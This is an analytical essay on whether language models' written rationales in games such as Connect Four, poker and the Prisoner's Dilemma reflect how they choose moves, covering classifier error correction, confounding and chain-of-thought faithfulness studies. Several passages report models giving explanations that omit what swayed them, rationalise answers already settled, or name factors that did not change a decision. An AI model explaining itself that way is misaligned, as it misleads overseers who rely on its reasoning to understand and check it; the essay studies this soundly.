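| Non-matches that model the opponent | 44 | 320 |
| **Rationales that model the opponent** | **440** | **800** |

Precision, the share of matches that are genuine, is 64% (396/620) for A and 96% for B. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of genuine cases that the list matches, which is 90% (396/440) for A and 60% for B. Specificity, the share of the other rationales that the list does not match, is 60% (336/560) for A and 90% for B. Kappa between the list and the human labels is 0.48 for A and 0.32 for B.

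Model B reasons about its opponent almost twice as often as model A, but the list makes A look more attentive. B's precision of 96% looks excellent, so measuring precision alone would have hidden most of the problem with B.

In practice people will read only a sample of the rationales. If they read 100 matches and 100 non-matches from model A, they should find about 64 genuine cases among the matches and 12 among the non-matches. Scaling each group back up to its full size gives about 397 genuine cases among the matches and 46 among the non-matches, for a recall of 90% and a true rate of 44%. Calculating recall directly from the sample gives 64/76, or 84%, which is too low because non-matches make up half the sample but only 38% of the rationales.

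### Correcting the rate

Once we know the sensitivity and specificity, we can correct an observed rate without reading every rationale. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula from the two sources of matches, which are the genuine cases that the classifier catches and the other cases that it flags by mistake:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

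Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. For the two models,

A: (0.62 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.5 = 44%

B: (0.50 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.5 = 80%

Each model's rate has to be corrected with error rates measured on its own rationales. If we had checked only model A's rationales and used its error rates for both models, B's corrected rate would have been 20%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 50%. We could easily have missed that mistake, because 20% is a plausible rate. With B's error rates, A's corrected rate would have been 104%, which we would have recognized as an error because a rate can't exceed 100%.

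*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real data, from judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, one comparison gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, for each model. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a useless one. For one judge on biology questions, it was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's.

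The formula divides by the denominator, so a small one magnifies errors. At 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 11 points in the corrected rate. As Fiedler points out, similar denominators don't make it safe to share error rates between models. For example, models A and B both have a denominator of exactly 0.5, but as a result of opposite mistakes.

The correction also adds uncertainty, because the error rates are estimates. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen rationales from each model. If we treat the rationales as independent, the corrected rates have margins of error of about 13 points for A and 14 for B. The gap between them is 36 points, give or take 19, so we can be fairly confident that B's rate is higher. With only 50 labels per model, the margin on the gap would be about 35 points, and we could hardly tell which rate is higher.

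A simpler option is to ignore the word list and report the share of the 200 hand-labelled rationales that model the opponent. The margin on the gap would then be only about 9 points. The formula gives a wider margin because it uses the hand labels only to estimate error rates, not to count the genuine cases in the sample. Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the hand-labelled share and adjusts it if the classifier's rate in the full set differs from its rate in the sample. In simulations, PPI++ was more stable than the formula.

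The formula is more useful for rationales that nobody has sampled, such as next month's games by the same model. It can still work if the model starts to reason about its opponent more or less often, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same. I would be wary of assuming this for a word list, because "block" and "counter" take on new meanings in a new game, and a new prompt gives the model new phrases to repeat. I would label a fresh sample whenever the game or the prompt changes.

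## Why an accurate mention may still not be a cause

Suppose that people have read every rationale and all the labels are correct, and that a model blocks far more often when its rationale mentions the opponent's threat than when it doesn't. This difference doesn't show that writing about the threat led the model to block. It can arise in several ways, and in most of them the text had no influence on the move.

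### Four structures behind the same words

A model playing tic-tac-toe might give the rationale "My opponent has two in the top row, so I must block" and then block. The arrows below run from cause to effect, and "position" includes the history of the game.

| Structure | Causes | Without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The text shapes the move | position → text → move | The model might miss the threat |
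| The move comes first and the text justifies it | position → move → text | The model blocks anyway |
| The position produces both | position → text; position → move | The model blocks anyway |
| The prompt produces the text alone | prompt → text; position → move | The model blocks anyway |

A model does a lot of computation before it writes a word, so it may already lean strongly towards one square when it starts its rationale. The rationale then has to fit that square, even though it appears before the move. The board position can also produce the rationale and the move separately. A threat on the board makes the model likely to write the word "threat" and likely to block, without either causing the other.

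A prompt that mentions the opponent can inflate how often the model does too, but this creates a link between the mentions and the model's moves only if a researcher pools games that used different prompts.

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists similar possibilities for maths and logic problems. In a "causal chain", the written steps determine the answer. In a "common cause", the instructions influence the answer and the steps merely explain it. This includes cases where the model justifies an answer it has already settled on and cases where it produces the steps and the answer side by side. In "full connection", both the instructions and the steps influence the answer. In "isolation", neither does, as when a model has memorised the answer.

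Researchers tested whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by altering the steps or the instructions and checking whether the answer changed. On school word problems, GPT-3.5's answers depended causally on its working, and wrong numbers there cut its accuracy from 74% to 2%. On long additions, wrong digits in the working lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but a false hint in the instructions lowered it to 23%. The same model can therefore use its written reasoning in one task and largely ignore it in another, so a finding about poker rationales may not hold for Connect Four.

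Newer training seems to help. *Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) found a causal chain on five of six tasks for DeepSeek-R1 and two of six for GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. It writes a long thinking trace and then a shorter worked answer, and only changes to the worked answer had a detectable effect. The trace may still have shaped the worked answer, which the researchers held fixed, but anyone counting words clearly can't treat the two texts as interchangeable.

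### How a threat can create a false link

In an invented example, the position causes both the text and the move. A model faces 100 positions with a threat and 100 without. A "block" is any move into a line where the opponent already has a mark, so the model can block even when there is no threat.

| | Rationales that mention blocking | Of these, blocks | Rationales that don't | Of these, blocks |
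|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| No threat | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| **All positions** | **110** | **74 (67%)** | **90** | **16 (18%)** |

Over all positions, the model blocks 67% of the time when it writes a mention and 18% when it doesn't, a gap of 49 percentage points. The gap is zero among positions with a threat, and also among positions without one. The threat is a confounder. Mentions are correlated with blocks only because most mentions come from positions with a threat, where the model usually blocks whether or not it writes a mention.

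Comparing only positions of the same kind would solve this problem, but only if the positions are sorted accurately. Suppose the program that looks for threats misclassifies 10% of each group. Among the positions it marks as threats, the model would then block 78% of the time with a mention and 47% without. Among the others, it would block 33% of the time with a mention and 11% without. Gaps of 31 and 22 points would remain even though the mentions have no effect on the moves. A program can find every threat in tic-tac-toe, but nobody has a complete list of what matters in a negotiation.

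Even if mentions were sorted perfectly and went with blocks among identical positions, the text might have prompted the block, or the model might have already decided to block and written text to match. Equal block rates with and without a mention would not prove that the text has no effect either, since it could help in some positions and do harm in others.

### The case that the rationale is the decision

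Payne and Alloui-Cros, whose models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, take the opposite view. They call a model's rationale "the decision-making process made visible" and "the pathway, not the echo". Their argument is serious, and the way language models work gives it some support.

The prompt asked for reasoning and then a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, so the model chose the letter with the reasoning already in its context. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue from this order that writing and thinking are not separate activities for such a system.

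They add that the rationales vary systematically with play. Outside the shortest matches, both companies' models cooperated less when their rationales included opponent modelling. After an opponent's defection, OpenAI's models retaliated 76% of the time if the rationale included opponent modelling, and never if it didn't. Gemini's rate of opponent modelling also changed after a defection. The argument is that there would be no reason for the rationales to vary so predictably if the models were only making up excuses.

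Their most interesting evidence comes from a mistake Gemini made. In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round, so matches lasted 1.33 rounds on average. Gemini almost always defected, as it should in so short a game. In one rationale, however, it miscalculated the expected length as four rounds, argued that cooperation would be worthwhile over a match that long, and cooperated. Four rounds is the correct answer for a 25% chance of ending, and Gemini cooperated 77% of the time in the tournament with that setting. Its move fits the mistaken calculation much better than the actual expected length.

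In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises. Before each action, they had to forecast the opponent's next action and state their confidence. The paper presents this as a way to make the reasoning "visible and analyzable". A separate forecast is easier to check than a passing remark, but asking for one doesn't ensure that the action depends on it.

### Testing the premises

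The text came first, so it could have influenced the choice, but the order does not show that it did. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes this point and reports tests of an older Anthropic model. Although the reasoning always came before the final answer, it changed that answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its reasoning when it could not answer without it. If so, an obvious block is probably more like an easy science question.

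*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models gave the same answer with and without written reasoning mostly when they already held a strong belief about the question. The reasoning may still be true in these cases. A player who sees the blocking move at once can explain it honestly and correctly afterwards, even though the explanation had no effect on the choice of move.

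A rationale may affect the move even if its sentences about the opponent have no effect. Many of the printed rationales end with a phrase such as "I will cooperate again", which surely makes the letter C more likely. In a narrow sense the rationale does constrain the move, but that closing phrase could account for the whole effect. The rationale also may not have been the first thing the model wrote, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models in these tournaments, can reason in a hidden trace before it replies.

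The systematic variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a position that produces both text and move would also make them vary together. Opening moves are the likeliest culprit. If a match ends with probability *p* after each round, it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average, so a share *p* of all moves are openings. Payne and Alloui-Cros's counts follow that share rather closely:

| Chance of ending after each round | Expected share of opening moves | Gemini rationales without opponent modelling | OpenAI rationales without opponent modelling |
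|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% (17 of 215) | 11% (27 of 243) |
| 25% | 25% | 19% (13 of 70) | 14% (44 of 314) |
| 75% | 75% | 70% (103 of 147) | 91% (10 of 11) |

On an opening move there is no history to model and no defection to punish. OpenAI's models cooperated in all 81 of the cases in the last column, as we would expect if most of them were openings. They can't all be openings, because a separate breakdown that leaves out first rounds still has 13% to 30% of rationales without opponent modelling. But the comparison of cooperation rates mixes openings with later moves, so whether a move was an opening may explain much of the difference. Some counts are also small. With a 10% chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in 16 of the 17 cases without opponent modelling, and two more defections would have erased the gap.

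The retaliation figures avoid this problem because they come only from later rounds. They imply that OpenAI's models retaliated in about 96 of 126 cases with opponent modelling and in none of 23 without. But this difference could also arise if the models chose their moves first and explained them afterwards. An explanation of retaliation almost has to mention what the opponent did, while cooperation can be explained by long-term gains alone. The label would then be a result of the move. Gemini retaliated 85% of the time even without opponent modelling, so its retaliation did not depend much on mentioning the opponent.

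Gemini's rate of opponent modelling fell from 79% to 70% after a defection. This shows that the history affects the text, but it doesn't show whether the text affects the move. The drop also fits poorly with the finding that Gemini cooperated less when it modelled the opponent, since Gemini was least willing to cooperate after a defection.

The mistaken sum is harder to explain away. The position gave the figure as 75%, so it can't by itself have produced both the text and the move. Perhaps Gemini misread the number before it wrote anything, and the misreading produced both. Or perhaps it leaned towards cooperating, as it occasionally did, and wrote a sum to fit. The coded sample included 146 rationales from that tournament that mentioned the time horizon, and this was the only one in which Gemini cooperated. To know whether the error caused the cooperation, we would need to know how many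 of the other 145 contained the same error and ended in defection. If none did, the case that the rationale caused the move would be much stronger.

Payne and Alloui-Cros give a second example, in which an OpenAI model's opponent had just defected, but the model wrote that both players had always cooperated, and then cooperated. They argue, correctly, that a model deciding from the real history would more likely have defected. But the stronger OpenAI model cooperated after about 18% of such defections in the tournament with the same setting, so a single case is weak evidence that the model acted on its mistaken account.

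The argument shows that the rationale could be part of the decision, and the mistaken sum makes this likely for at least one move. It doesn't justify assuming the same of every rationale.

### More accurate when they mention the opponent's reasoning

In a newer study, Zhang and Sarkar found a link between what models write about the opponent and how well they play. They gave models access to 30 of an opponent's past actions and asked for the best response. They then separated the trials in which the reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice ("the opponent expects me to choose X, so..."). They call this explicit mentalizing.

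| | Accuracy without mentalizing | Accuracy with mentalizing | Share of trials with mentalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.3% | 40.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 12.4% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.7% | 20.6% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 10.4% | 21.4% | 65.7% |

All four models were more accurate in the trials with mentalizing, and three were roughly twice as accurate. According to the paper's abstract, mentalizing "substantially improves overall performance". But these figures pool four games and three levels of noise in the opponent's history, and the games differed greatly in difficulty. At the lowest noise level, Sonnet's accuracy was 81%, 61%, 14% and 2% in the four games.

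Suppose the games had equal numbers of trials, and Sonnet mentalized in 10% of trials in the two easier games and 2% in the two harder ones, which gives the observed 6% overall. If mentalizing had no effect, Sonnet would still score 61% in trials with mentalizing and 38% in trials without it. Both figures are too high because they leave out the noisier histories, but the 22-point gap is almost the same as the real gap of 21. Zhang and Sarkar don't report how mentalizing varied between the games, so this is only a possibility. Accuracy split by game, noise level and type of opponent would largely settle the question.

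Comparing the models doesn't support the causal reading either. Sonnet mentalized least but had the highest overall accuracy, about 21% when its two accuracy figures are combined, against 17% to 18% for the others. Zhang and Sarkar say they measure whether reasoning and action are consistent, not whether one causes the other.

### Naming a factor without being moved by it

A model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a bias in the prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that newer models also used hints in the prompt without mentioning them.

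Both studies planted the influence, whereas Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same thing in ordinary questions. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both and changed their facts or standards to support it. When asked if an Indian river lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly said no. When the places were swapped, it said that "south of" has no real meaning between continents and wrongly said no again.

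By a strict criterion, this happened in 13% of 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The lean towards yes or no was partly detectable inside the models before they began to reason, which fits the idea that the answer came before the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues don't regard this as settled, because changing the wording might also change which facts a model recalls.

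The opposite failure, mentioning a factor that did not affect the decision, matters more for word counts, because they depend on what models mention. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, studied decisions that involved no opponent. Four models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system, and then explain the decision. For cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, Tafveez changed one detail of the scenario and checked whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation named the detail.

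When the stated probability of a problem rose to 70%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the higher probability in 92% to 97% of its explanations, depending on the method of counting, but changed its decision in only 30% of the 37 cases. In another test, the evidence was described as a report that might exist, whereas the original had offered only background records. This changed 48% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the explanations mentioned it. Explanations and decisions were more consistent when the cost of inspection was removed, which changed at least 91% of decisions and was mentioned in nearly every explanation.

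Some of these results have an innocent explanation, since a model can take a probability into account and still decide that the inspection is too expensive. Tafveez also selected the cases because a change might matter in them, so the percentages don't describe decisions in general. The prompt required the decision before the reasoning, so the printed explanation could not have shaped the decision. The result still shows that a mention may be weak evidence of causal use, because a model can easily repeat a number from the prompt or the word "opponent".

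### Text that helps without meaning what it says

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) go further than any of these studies. They accept that models often do better when they write at length before answering, but they deny that readers can treat the text as a record of thinking. They harshly criticize research that infers from phrases such as "aha" or "wait" in a trace that the model had an insight or checked its work. The same criticism could be made of counting how often a model writes "my opponent".

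Kambhampati and colleagues' best evidence comes from small models trained to solve mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a written record of a search for the way out, and the correct path. They then swapped the records so that each maze came with the search from a different maze. Models trained on these irrelevant records did as well as models trained on the matching ones, or better. Accuracy dipped only when training mixed correct and swapped records. They take this to mean that the models benefited from a consistent pattern in the text and not from its meaning.

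If that happens in games, deleting a rationale could make a model play worse even if the model never used what the rationale said about its opponent. However, the maze result may not apply to chatbots. The maze models learned from records unrelated to the maze they were solving, whereas a chatbot was trained on many explanations in which "so I must block" comes just before a block. GPT-3.5's results on word problems also suggest that the content matters, since wrong numbers in the working made nearly all its answers wrong.

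## Checking the words against the position, the forecast and the move

Much of a rationale is either true or false, whether or not it influences the move. It can make claims about the board ("My opponent has two in the top row"), the move ("this move blocks them") and the opponent ("they will go for the diagonal next"). A program that encodes the rules can often check such claims against a saved game, so this step needs no new runs of the model.

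### How to check a claim

To check a threat, the program takes the saved board, gives the opponent the turn and tries every legal move. If one of them wins, the threat is real. The program then plays the model's actual move and tries the opponent's replies again. If the old winning reply no longer wins, the move was an effective block. This second search can also find a new winning reply. In Connect Four, for example, a piece drops to the lowest free square of its column, so a move can make the square above it available to the opponent.

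The first step is to find the claims in the text. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) did this with text patterns. Seven models played 1,000 hands of Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. A program searched the models' text for statements about the player's own hand, its chance of winning and the price of calling relative to the pot, then compared them with the game engine's values. A stated price counted as correct if it was within five percentage points of the engine's value.

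These checks can also be wrong. In one poker hand, the model Kimi K2 held the queen and jack of hearts, and the table showed the 2, 4 and 6 of hearts and the 9 of diamonds. Kimi wrote that it had a queen-high flush. Singla and colleagues call this a hallucination and say Kimi still needed a fifth heart. But Kimi's two hearts and the three on the table make five, so Kimi was right.

They also fault Kimi for mentioning the ace and king of hearts, which were neither in its hand nor on the table. Kimi brought them up because an opponent holding either might have a higher flush. The program counts any mention of a card the player can't see as an invention, so it can penalise a model for thinking about what its opponent holds. It is worth reading some of the "errors" a checker finds before trusting its totals.

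### A threat in column 2

A good test case is a Connect Four rationale that Cipolina-Kun and colleagues published on the website of LAION, an AI research organisation. The player, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, wrote, "I need to block the opponent's potential win", and said that the opponent had two pieces in column 2 and could get three in a row vertically. It added that column 3 would help it build a horizontal threat, and chose action 3.

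The board has five x's and four o's, so x moved first and the model is o. The trace doesn't label the columns. The documentation for OpenSpiel, the software library that runs the games, numbers actions from 0 in its tic-tac-toe example. If Connect Four works the same way, the columns run from 0 to 6, as below. Row numbers start at the bottom, and (o) marks where the model's piece lands.

| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
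|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | | | | | |
| 5 | | | | | | | |
| 4 | | | x | | | | |
| 3 | | o | x | | | | |
| 2 | o | x | o | | | | |
| 1 | x | o | x | (o) | | | |

The top two pieces in column 2 are both x, so the opponent could indeed make three in a row there. A win takes four, and the column has two free squares left, so the threat is real. But it isn't urgent, because the opponent would need two more turns and the model could still block after the first.

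The model played in the next column, which doesn't stop the vertical line because the only way to block one is to play on top of it.

The rationale also doesn't mention that the opponent is one piece away from completing a diagonal. The opponent has three pieces running from the bottom of column 0 to row 3 of column 2, and a piece in row 4 of column 3 would complete the line. Nobody can play there until column 3 has three pieces below that square, and the model's move is the first of them.

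The move also gives the model three of its own on a diagonal, which it could complete at row 4 of column 0. The reason given for the move omits this benefit, so the move may be better than that reason suggests.

These conclusions depend on how the columns are numbered. If the text and the action both counted from 1, "column 2" would contain only one of the opponent's pieces, so the named threat would not exist. But the move would land on top of the two x's and block the vertical line, so only the column named in the explanation would be wrong. Anyone who automates this check can print a few boards after the move to see where the piece went. The word lists that Cipolina-Kun and colleagues printed match "block", "opponent", "win" and "threat" in this rationale under either numbering.

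### Mentions and effective blocks

Suppose a model faces 100 positions in which the opponent has exactly one way to win on the next turn. We can sort its moves by whether the model claims in its text to block that win and whether the move blocks it. The numbers are invented.

| | Move stops the threat | Move doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Text claims to block** | 48 | 12 |
| **Text doesn't claim to block** | 22 | 18 |

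In the 48 cases at the top left, the claim is true. We would expect this from a model that detected the threat and responded to it, but also from one that chose the square for another reason and then used the threat to explain its choice.

The 12 cases at the top right are false claims. The model may have misread the board or written a stock phrase. A false claim can still be faithful, because a mistaken assessment that column 3 stops the threat may have caused the model to play there.

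The 22 cases at the bottom left are silent blocks, in which the model blocked a threat it hadn't mentioned. It may have seen the threat, or it may have been lucky. With seven open columns, a player who picks at random would block about 14% of the time, so the baseline for the block rate should be 14%, not zero.

Most of the 18 cases at the bottom right are probably missed threats. In some, the model may have won the game immediately and had no need to block, so these wins need a separate count.

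A keyword count would give only the 60 mentions. The table also shows that 80% of the claims were true (48 of 60) and that 31% of the blocks were unannounced (22 of 70).

Claims to block in positions without a threat need their own table, and which positions those are depends on how a threat is defined. If a threat means that the opponent can win on the next turn, the Connect Four rationale belongs in that table, because the opponent had no winning move. If any open line with two adjacent pieces counts as a threat, the rationale is a false claim instead.

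### Scoring the forecast

Forecasts are harder to check than threats. The conditional forecast "They will complete the row unless I block" can't be tested once the model blocks. The engine can confirm that the winning move was available, but not that this opponent would have played it.

A single rationale can also contain several forecasts. In one poker hand that Singla and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 raised with an ace and a queen. It predicted that the raise would make player 2 fold and player 4 either fold or go all in. Player 4 folded, but player 2 went all in. Only the forecast about player 4 was correct, so a single label for the whole rationale would lose information.

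Luck matters too. If an opponent goes left 70% of the time, a model that has worked this out and predicts "left" will still be wrong in 30% of rounds. Asking for a probability helps, because researchers can then use the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. If the opponent is a program with known probabilities, researchers can put the true probability in place of the outcome, which removes the luck.

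In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) compare forecasts with known probabilities in this way. The models watch games of Rock, Paper, Scissors without playing and estimate the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Wang and Liu then average three measures of error: cross-entropy (which heavily penalises giving a low probability to something likely), the Brier score, and the error in the expected payoff.

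The three measures can disagree sharply. If every round is a draw and the model predicts half wins and half losses, the expected payoff is zero either way. The payoff measure therefore shows no error, but the Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, is 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5. Wang and Liu leave the Brier score unscaled because they take its maximum to be 1, but the form they use can reach 2, so it can count for more in the average than they intended. Reporting the measures separately would avoid this problem.

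### Literal and functional theory of mind

We usually assume that a person who can predict what someone else will do will use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that we can't assume this of language models, and that most tests of theory of mind therefore measure the wrong thing. They define two quantities.

The error in literal theory of mind, or predicting others' actions, is the distance between the actions the model predicted and the actions the other player took. In the experiments, this is the percentage of wrong predictions.

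The measure of functional theory of mind, or adapting to others, is regret:

regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the model's payoff in round *t*, and *r*\*ₜ is the payoff that the best possible play against that opponent would have earned. Regret can be calculated without a forecast, so it applies equally well to a model that never writes about its opponent.

Riemer and colleagues connect the two with a third quantity, the regret of an imaginary player who always plays the best response to the model's stated forecasts. In the Rock, Paper, Scissors games against single-action opponents, this player did much better than the older models but much worse than the DeepSeek model.

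They also tested how well Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, chose its move when told what the opponent was about to play. Even with this correct forecast, it lost 0.24 points a round at Rock, Paper, Scissors against opponents that always repeated one action, or 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximising the reward. A simple learning program lost only 0.08, although it received neither the forecast nor the payoff table.

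The literal score depends heavily on how researchers obtain the forecast. Mixtral, an older model, predicted these opponents correctly 97% of the time when researchers took the forecast from its next-word probabilities, 60% when they asked it a question, and 34% when it reasoned before answering, which is about chance. So it makes sense to collect forecasts in the format the model plays in.

### Separate scores in hide-and-seek

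Xie and colleagues built their hide-and-seek benchmark to score these links separately. In each round, both players simultaneously choose one of two actions. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse. In the main live tests, a model plays 20 matches of 50 rounds against each opponent.

The opponents are programs. Some follow simple rules, such as repeating an action that won and switching after a loss. Others form beliefs about the model. ToM0 estimates how often the model chooses each action, while ToM1 and ToM2 assume that the model is a lower-level learner. The researchers can look inside these programs, so they know in every round how likely the opponent is to choose each action and what it expects the model to do.

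#### Payoff and forecast error

As in the Battle of the Sexes, a forecast can be far off without lowering the payoff. If the opponent will choose the first action with 90% probability, a forecast of 51% has a squared error of 0.15 but still leads to the best response.

Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to copy best replies. As seeker against ToM2, it lost an average of 13.5 points a match before this training and gained 2.3 afterwards. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. A second version, trained to write out a prediction and a best action before its move, also played better. But on six saved histories, its forecasts were less accurate than always saying 50%, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

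In another training run, the seeker's payoff improved from −13.7 to −4.3 while its accuracy at predicting the opponent's action fell from 70% to 60%. This result comes from only six matches, so it is more an illustration than a finding.

#### Does the stated best action fit the stated forecast?

In the benchmark's structured format, the model names the opponent's strategy, predicts the opponent's next action, states its own best action and then gives its final action. The researchers examined 1,000 decisions that an untrained Qwen2.5-7B made in each role. The final action matched the stated best action every time, so checking only these two steps would have shown perfect consistency.

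The link before it, from the stated prediction to the stated best action, was much weaker. A seeker should name the action it predicts its opponent will take, and a hider should name the other one. The model did this in 959 of the 1,000 decisions as hider but in only 394 as seeker, which is worse than chance. Since there are only two actions, it apparently named the one it had not predicted 96% of the time as hider and 61% of the time as seeker. It seems to have favoured that action in both roles, although it is correct only for a hider. The high score as hider may therefore be little evidence that the model understood the task.

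A model can be consistent at every link and still forecast poorly and lose. After one round of training that rewarded accurate probabilities and consistent fields, each link was consistent in at least 99% of decisions. But the model's forecasts were still less accurate than always predicting 50% (a squared error of 0.117, against 0.078 for the constant prediction), and it lost an average of 4.4 points a match.

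Adding these fields can change how a model plays. GPT-5.4 earned 9 more points per match as a hider against ToM2 when it had to fill them in. Qwen2.5-32B earned about 27 to 32 fewer points against the opponent that repeats winning actions, although some of the Qwen prompts also differed in other ways. Forecasts collected this way come from a model that has been told to forecast, and it may play differently when it hasn't been.

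#### Supplying the correct belief

Xie and colleagues also tested how GPT-5.4 acts when given a correct belief about its opponent. They took 54 decisions from six saved matches and gave the model an estimate of what the opponent expected it to do. The model chose the best action in 36 of the 54 cases (66.7%) when the estimate was its own, and in 52 (96.3%) when it was the opponent's actual belief.

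Even when told what the opponent believes, the model still has to work out how the opponent will act and then how to reply. But a short rule would be enough, such as "a hider who expects you to go left will tend to go right." So the test doesn't show what kind of reasoning GPT-5.4 used.

The content of the belief did matter. The researchers also supplied beliefs from other matches, and the model then lost an average of 0.30 points more per decision than with the true beliefs. If just having a belief had helped, the wrong ones would have worked as well.

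GPT-5.4 was much weaker at forming the belief. In a separate test with 24 matches, its reports of what the opponent expected had a squared error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 from always answering 50%. Together, these results suggest that this model's main difficulty was inferring the belief from the history. Llama 3 70B still made mistakes even when the prompt included the correct action. Neither test measured whether the models form such beliefs without being asked.

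### Negotiators who know what the other side wants

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities should be able to concede terms it cares little about and demand something valuable in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of a Qwen3 model that bargained over a car. The deal had ten terms, including the price, colour, delivery date and warranty, and each side weighted them privately. In some conditions, one or both sides also received a ranked list of what the other wanted.

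A second model read the reasoning traces and extracted each negotiator's beliefs about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and the right direction, such as a lower price. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, and sellers improved more slowly.

Some of this accuracy is less impressive because an informed negotiator could copy its beliefs from the list in the prompt. But uninformed negotiators also did better than chance, which required inferring something from the conversation or from what buyers and sellers usually want.

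The bargaining results, over 100 negotiations per condition, differ. A utility of 0 means the deal is no better than walking away, and 1 is the ideal outcome.

| Who received the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

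When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it is safer to conclude that the information didn't help the seller than that it did harm.

The seller probably used the information, by the definition of causal use, since supplying it changed the outcome. The seller seems to have used it to accommodate the buyer.

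To see how this happened, Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers for each new offer. The first measures concessions:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ)

The sum covers the terms that the negotiator mentions when it reasons about the other side. The sign *d* is +1 if the negotiator believes the other side wants more of the term and −1 if it believes the other side wants less, and Δ is the change in the negotiator's offer. The second number, *g*, is the average change in the negotiator's own most important terms, positive when the change favours the negotiator.

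Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a late delivery date. It writes that the buyer wants a lower price and cuts its price by 0.2, on a scale where the full range is 1, so *c* is 0.2. If it asks for nothing in return, *g* is (−0.2 + 0)/2 = −0.1. If it makes a trade by also moving the delivery date by 0.3 in its own favour, *g* is (−0.2 + 0.3)/2 = +0.05.

In the experiment, *g* was usually near zero or negative when a negotiator made a concession. This isn't conclusive, because a seller can sensibly cut its price now and get something back in the buyer's next offer, and *g* doesn't include that later gain. The final utilities do include it, and informed sellers were no better off. Final prices also followed the first price proposed much more closely than they followed the negotiators' actual priorities.

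The researchers then made both sides write down a trade before each offer, with something to give and something to ask for. Individual turns looked more strategic, so scoring only the text would have shown an improvement. But among informed negotiators, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

### A blended score can hide a mismatch

*Poker Arena* includes a score for "opponent reading" that combines text and behaviour:

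score = 0.5 × adaptation + 0.5 × text quality

For the text half, three judge models rate up to 50 rationales from each player. A rationale gets 0 if it doesn't mention an opponent, 1 for a generic mention, and 2 if it describes a specific tendency and adjusts the strategy to it. Singla and colleagues average these ratings and divide by 2, so the result lies between 0 and 1. The judges' input includes the rationale, the betting round and the type of action, but not the opponent's record, so the ratings can't show whether the described tendency is real. In many cases, researchers could check this against the game logs.

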